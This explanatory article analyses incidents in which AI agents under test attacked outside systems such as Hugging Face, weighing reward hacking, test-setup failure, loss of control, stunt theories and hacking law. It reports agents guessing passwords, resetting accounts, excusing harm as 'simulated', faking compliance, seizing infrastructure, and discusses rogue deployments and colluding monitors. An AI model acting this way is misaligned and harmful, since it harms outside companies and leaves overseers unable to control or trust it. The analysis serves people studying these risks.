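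In about one in 4,000 training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the setting was simulated. In these episodes it guessed large numbers of passwords or reset other accounts, often because the intended solution was unavailable. This rationalising is therefore fairly general, but it rarely leads to anything as serious as an attack on a real company.

The habit also depends heavily on the situation. Anthropic had several models take over from the points where the original agents were about to do harm. Opus 5 declined every time it took over just before Mythos 5 committed to its harmful package, but almost always went ahead when it took over just before the internal research model attacked its neighbours. An agent with a settled wish to attack outsiders would be unlikely to behave so differently in the two cases. However, these replays lasted only one turn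 and began with another model's actions, which may have influenced the result.

Mythos 5, by contrast, attacked outsiders in both Anthropic's and AISI's tests and did badly in simulations of both. It has a strong tendency to complete tasks even when this harms other people, which is serious even though there is no evidence that it wants to harm them.

### Operational failure

In July, Anthropic explained its incidents mainly as failures of the test setup, and many security experts took a similar view of the other cases. The best argument for this explanation is that agents with no route to a real system cannot attack one, whatever their intent. The Claude agents had also received a false description of their environment, so it was reasonable to suspect that they had simply made a mistake.

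Joshua Saxe, co-founder of the startup Abundant Security, said in Scientific American that OpenAI's test was "totally normal" and that his field has worked this way for years. He thinks the difference is that models are now powerful enough for failures in a test to affect real systems.

Saxe's version explains why familiar practices became dangerous, but it explains little about intent. OpenAI's agents had received no false story about Hugging Face but still attacked it. In Anthropic's replays, some models stopped where others continued, so the setup alone did not determine what an agent did. An operational failure and a model's bad behavior can both contribute to the same incident.

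### Learned reward hacking

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, written before METR's report, calls the breach a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success in unintended ways. It describes a model learning goals at several levels: to succeed at its current task, to repeat the kinds of actions that helped before, and to gain capabilities that make it more successful in general.

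This account fits most of the evidence. OpenAI found that it had rewarded cheating in training, and the only Claude model that reproduced the Hugging Face attack was one that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack. The account also explains the agents' interest in credentials and better internet access without assuming that they wanted power for its own sake.

Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't want. The comparison suits Mythos 5's attempt to solve a challenge through a stranger's software project. It suits the breach of Hugging Face less well, because the genie exploits what the wisher forgot to say, whereas OpenAI's agents had read that they must use the assigned flaw, and many looked for ways to fake compliance.

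Reward hacking is still the best single explanation of what the agents were after, but it doesn't fully explain why they cooperated or how they justified their actions. Some agents gave up their own chance of a reward to help others, which needs a further explanation, such as training in teamwork. Anthropic also found that mild biased reasoning did not become more common during training, though it probably would have if rewards had been directly reinforcing it.

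### A sign of losing control

Others see the incidents as early signs that people could lose control of AI and be unable to stop or correct it. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* says that this loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years, and that events are now supporting arguments that were once theoretical. Anthropic also calls this summer's incidents "valuable warning shots".

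Cotra holds a version of this view. According to Platformer, her post described how the investigation had changed her understanding of the attack, which involved more agents than previously known, including some that volunteered to end their runs early. Her podcast interview appeared under the quotation "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get."

In the interview, she worries that AI agents serving as future monitors and investigators might collude with the agents they are supposed to watch. She also points out that the agents at OpenAI had internet access and could have emailed someone about the attack, but none did.

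Patel raises the possibility of a rogue deployment, in which copies of a model run on a company's computers outside the company's control. He thinks agents could plausibly have set one up when they gained administrator access to an OpenAI cluster, but that they probably did not. Cotra replies that she does not know what the cluster would have let them do. The agents were easy to notice and OpenAI shut them down fairly quickly, but she wonders what less conspicuous agents might have tried.

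The agents in these cases drew attention to themselves, rarely thought about hiding from people and mostly pursued a better score. That is good evidence that they were not planning to escape human control. A rogue deployment could be dangerous for years if it tampered with the systems meant to find it and then influenced the training of later models, but nothing made public shows these agents attempting this.

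The agents' apparent lack of intent to escape is only weak evidence against the danger, because people can lose control of agents that don't want to be free. OpenAI did not know for about a week that its agents were attacking another company, and agents took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure while trying to pass a test. The agents were skilled enough to do this with little intent to escape. The incidents support the view that loss of control is a practical risk, but we can't infer much from them about how soon a catastrophe might follow.

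### Suspicions of a publicity stunt

AI companies benefit when people think their models are formidable, and Pinsent Masons reports suspicion of a stunt. That suspicion is worth testing against the other cases as well as AISI's, but the evidence is very hard to reconcile with a staged breach. Hugging Face detected the attack, disclosed it and went to law enforcement before OpenAI had connected it with its own tests. Outside researchers found further traces of OpenAI's agents that the company had not fully described. Anthropic later published an assessment that made its models look worse than its first account had, and admitted that it had trained one of them badly.

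Companies choose what to emphasise, as OpenAI did when it first described how it had discovered the breach. That is a reason to be wary of a developer's description of its models' motives or abilities, but not to doubt that the attacks happened.

### Intent in hacking law

Hacking offences often depend on what a person knew. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic offence only if they intend to gain access to a program or data and know that the access is unauthorised. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies in many cases to someone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization".

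These rules fit the incidents poorly because the knowledge and the legal responsibility lie with different actors. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that they had no authority to touch Hugging Face, which is close to the knowledge the British offence requires, but an AI agent is not a legal person and cannot be convicted. OpenAI's staff can be, but on the public evidence they did not know about the attack while it was happening. They had intended their agents to break into test programs.

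AISI's staff knew more about the risk, since they had deliberately given hacking agents internet access. But accepting a risk that an agent might attack someone is different from knowing that it is doing so. Another offence in the British Act covers recklessness about damaging a computer or interfering with its operation, but the accused must still know that the act is unauthorised.

Civil claims for negligence may suit these cases better, because they depend on whether the people running the test took reasonable care. A court could ask who left the connection open and who ignored the alert, without deciding what the agent believed.
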